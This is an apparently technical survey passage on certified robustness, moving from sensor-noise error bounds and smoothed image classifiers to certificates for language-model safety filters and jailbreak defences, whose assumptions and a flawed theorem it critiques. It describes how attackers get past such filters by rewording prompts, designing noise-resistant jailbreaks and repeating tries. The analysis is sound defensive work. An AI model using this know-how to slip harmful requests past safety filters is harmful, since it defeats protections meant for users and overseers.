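An average-case guarantee is the right kind for sensor noise, because the noise is random rather than chosen to cause errors. Suppose a camera takes 32 by 32 pixel pictures, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 in each colour value, or about 8 brightness levels. The noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, and its largest change to any single value is typically about 28 levels. A maximum-norm certificate at 8/255 only allows changes of up to 8 levels, so it covers practically none of these noisy pictures. At a Euclidean radius of 1.7, even the best smoothed classifiers have certificates for only a minority of images, and the smoothing this requires lowers their accuracy.

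The operator should instead collect labelled frames from the camera, count the classifier's errors and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate. This test runs the deployed system, so it includes the effects of rounding and preprocessing, and it counts the classifier's errors directly.

The main risk is that the noise differs from what the bound assumes. Noise from the random arrival of light grows with brightness, and some pixels read too high in every frame. To check, the operator can photograph a motionless scene many times and see whether the noise has the assumed size and is independent between frames. If part of the noise repeats, an error on one frame will tend to recur on the next, so 10,000 frames of one scene count as far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. The bound also stops being valid when lighting conditions or the camera's software change. If someone may tamper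 with the scene or the signal, the bound doesn't apply, and the operator needs a guarantee against deliberate changes.

### An image classifier facing an attacker with a bounded budget

Here an attacker is searching for a shift that causes an error, so the guarantee has to cover every shift within the budget. For example, Sun and colleagues measured a smoothed classifier with a denoiser on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5. Its certified accuracy is 74.4% at radius 0, 64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. If the attacker is limited to a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the operator can run this classifier in two ways.

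| Policy | Correct answers under attack | Wrong answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always return the winning label | at least 64.4% | at most 35.6% |
| Answer only if the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 | at least 52.4% | at most 25.6% |

With the second policy, a wrong answer requires the classifier to be wrong on the original image, which happens for at most 25.6% of images. But the attacker's shift can use up 0.5 of an image's radius, so only images that start with a radius of 1.0 are sure to get an answer. Demanding certificates therefore reduces the possible errors by 10 points, and the guaranteed correct answers fall by 12. It makes sense where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. (The figures leave out sampling error and the small false-certificate rate of sampled votes.)

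The budget itself needs evidence. An attacker who can submit any image has no reason to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, even if the changes must escape notice, as the brightness example shows. A budget is credible if something enforces it, such as a comparison with a trusted copy of the image.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The second policy can't hide certificates completely, because each refusal reveals that the image lacked a sufficient radius.

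### A filter that an attacker can query many times

A filter for a language model decides whether to block a prompt or an answer. Certificates from 2025 and 2026 cover several parts of such a system. *CluCERT* (2025) and *AdaptDel* (2025) certify text classifiers, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsLev, an earlier method for certifying them. Chen and colleagues certify language models that detect harmful prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) checks toxicity classifiers.

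Other certificates concern the answers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revises the certificate of SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a chat model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the safety of whole conversations. Seferis and colleagues consider models that receive an image along with the prompt.

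| Certificate | Changes covered | Condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *CluCERT* | a stated number of modified tokens | counts replaced tokens, not inserted ones |
| *AdaptDel* | a stated number of insertions, deletions and substitutions | the classifier runs on copies with random deletions |
| LipsLev | a stated number of character edits | a specially trained convolutional network |
| Chen and colleagues | about two token substitutions on average | an extremely low alarm threshold |
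| *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | prompts from attacks that fit the assumption | attacks usually fail once enough characters change |
| Liu and colleagues | up to five character edits per message | samples stand in for worst cases |
| Kezins and colleagues | a region of internal activations | the region represents harmful text |
| Seferis and colleagues | image changes of bounded length, with the text fixed | the judge errs equally often in both directions |

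None of them covers free rewording, which is what an attacker would try first.

Chen and colleagues' result shows how little the usual noise can certify in text. One version of their detector hides each token with probability 0.1 and averages the verdicts over many copies. If an adversary has changed $d$ tokens, only the copies that hide all $d$ of them are sure to be unaffected, a share of $0.1^d$. Even for a perfect detector, the guaranteed average is therefore 0.01 after two changes and 0.0001 after four. To certify anything, the system has to flag any input whose average reaches a threshold of 0.000046. At that threshold, the average certified radius with GPT-4o as the detector is about 2 tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

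Such a low threshold is also burdensome to use, because the operator would need about 65,000 runs of the detector without a single alarm to be 95% confident that a harmless prompt is below it. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts, but they say this doesn't provide an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Larger radii deserve suspicion. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median radius of 8 tokens for a method that keeps a random 70% of the user's tokens in each vote. But a changed token then appears in 70% of the votes, which is enough to give an adversary a majority, so the method can't guarantee anything against even one change. The proof correctly requires the winning margin to exceed $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of votes without a changed token, but the theorem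 gives the threshold as $1-2\rho$. Even with the theorem's incorrect threshold, 100,000 votes allow at most 7 changed tokens, which is below the reported median.

SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for adversarial prompts that always fail once $k$ or more of their characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* finds that success rates instead decline gradually as more characters change, and assumes only that attacks fail with a stated probability after $k$ or more changes. This assumption fits the tested attacks better, but the certificate still doesn't rule out a prompt that survives such changes, which an attacker can design.

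Liu and colleagues bound the chance that a model stays safe over several turns with an attacker. If the worst-case chance of staying safe in one turn is $p$, the chance of staying safe for $k$ turns is at least $p^k$. For GPT-4o this gives 0.44 over five turns and 0.20 over ten. They report higher bounds of 0.55 and 0.32, partly by using $\beta$, the chance that a conversation stays safe and also keeps some distance from unsafe states. Because $\beta$ adds a condition to staying safe, it can't be greater than $p$. Yet for Llama 2 they use $\beta=0.79$ and $p=0.78$, which can only come from estimation error. $p^k$ is the safer figure, but it also relies on samples. Even 100 safe responses out of 100 would show only that $p$ is at least 0.97 at 95% confidence, which gives 0.74 over ten turns, and only for the states and messages sampled.

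Kezins and colleagues work with a classifier's internal activations instead of text edits. They draw boxes around the activations for known toxic texts and check whether the classifier's last layer flags every point in a box. The check is exact, and it found unflagged points for all three classifiers they trained. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already had scores far below the alarm threshold, so a box around all of them was bound to fail, and ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. A successful proof would also have had limited value, since a reworded text may have activations outside every box.

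For images, Seferis and colleagues make noisy copies of the picture, run the model on each copy, and have a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful. The certificate covers the majority verdict. Using 100 copies takes 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 for an ordinary answer. It gives about half the certified radius that 10,000 copies give.

The proof assumes that the judge mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones as often as the reverse. A judge might instead approve every harmless answer and 20% of harmful ones. If 47.5% of the answers are harmless, it approves 58% of all answers, and the formula wrongly certifies that most are harmless. The certificate also covers only the verdict, so an operator who sends the user one of the sampled answers may still send a harmful one.

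Worst-case reasoning is appropriate for such a filter because attackers search for prompts that get through, but nobody has a proof that covers every way to phrase a request. A certificate can guarantee that small edits to a blocked prompt will also be blocked. A request rewritten from scratch is a different input, which may have no certificate. Even if the filter rarely misses, an attacker who keeps trying will soon get a prompt through. The operator therefore also needs to have skilled attackers test the filter and to limit the number of tries. If one rewording in 1,000 gets through and the tries are independent, blocking an account after ten flagged prompts keeps its chance of success near 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal or opens new accounts will do better.
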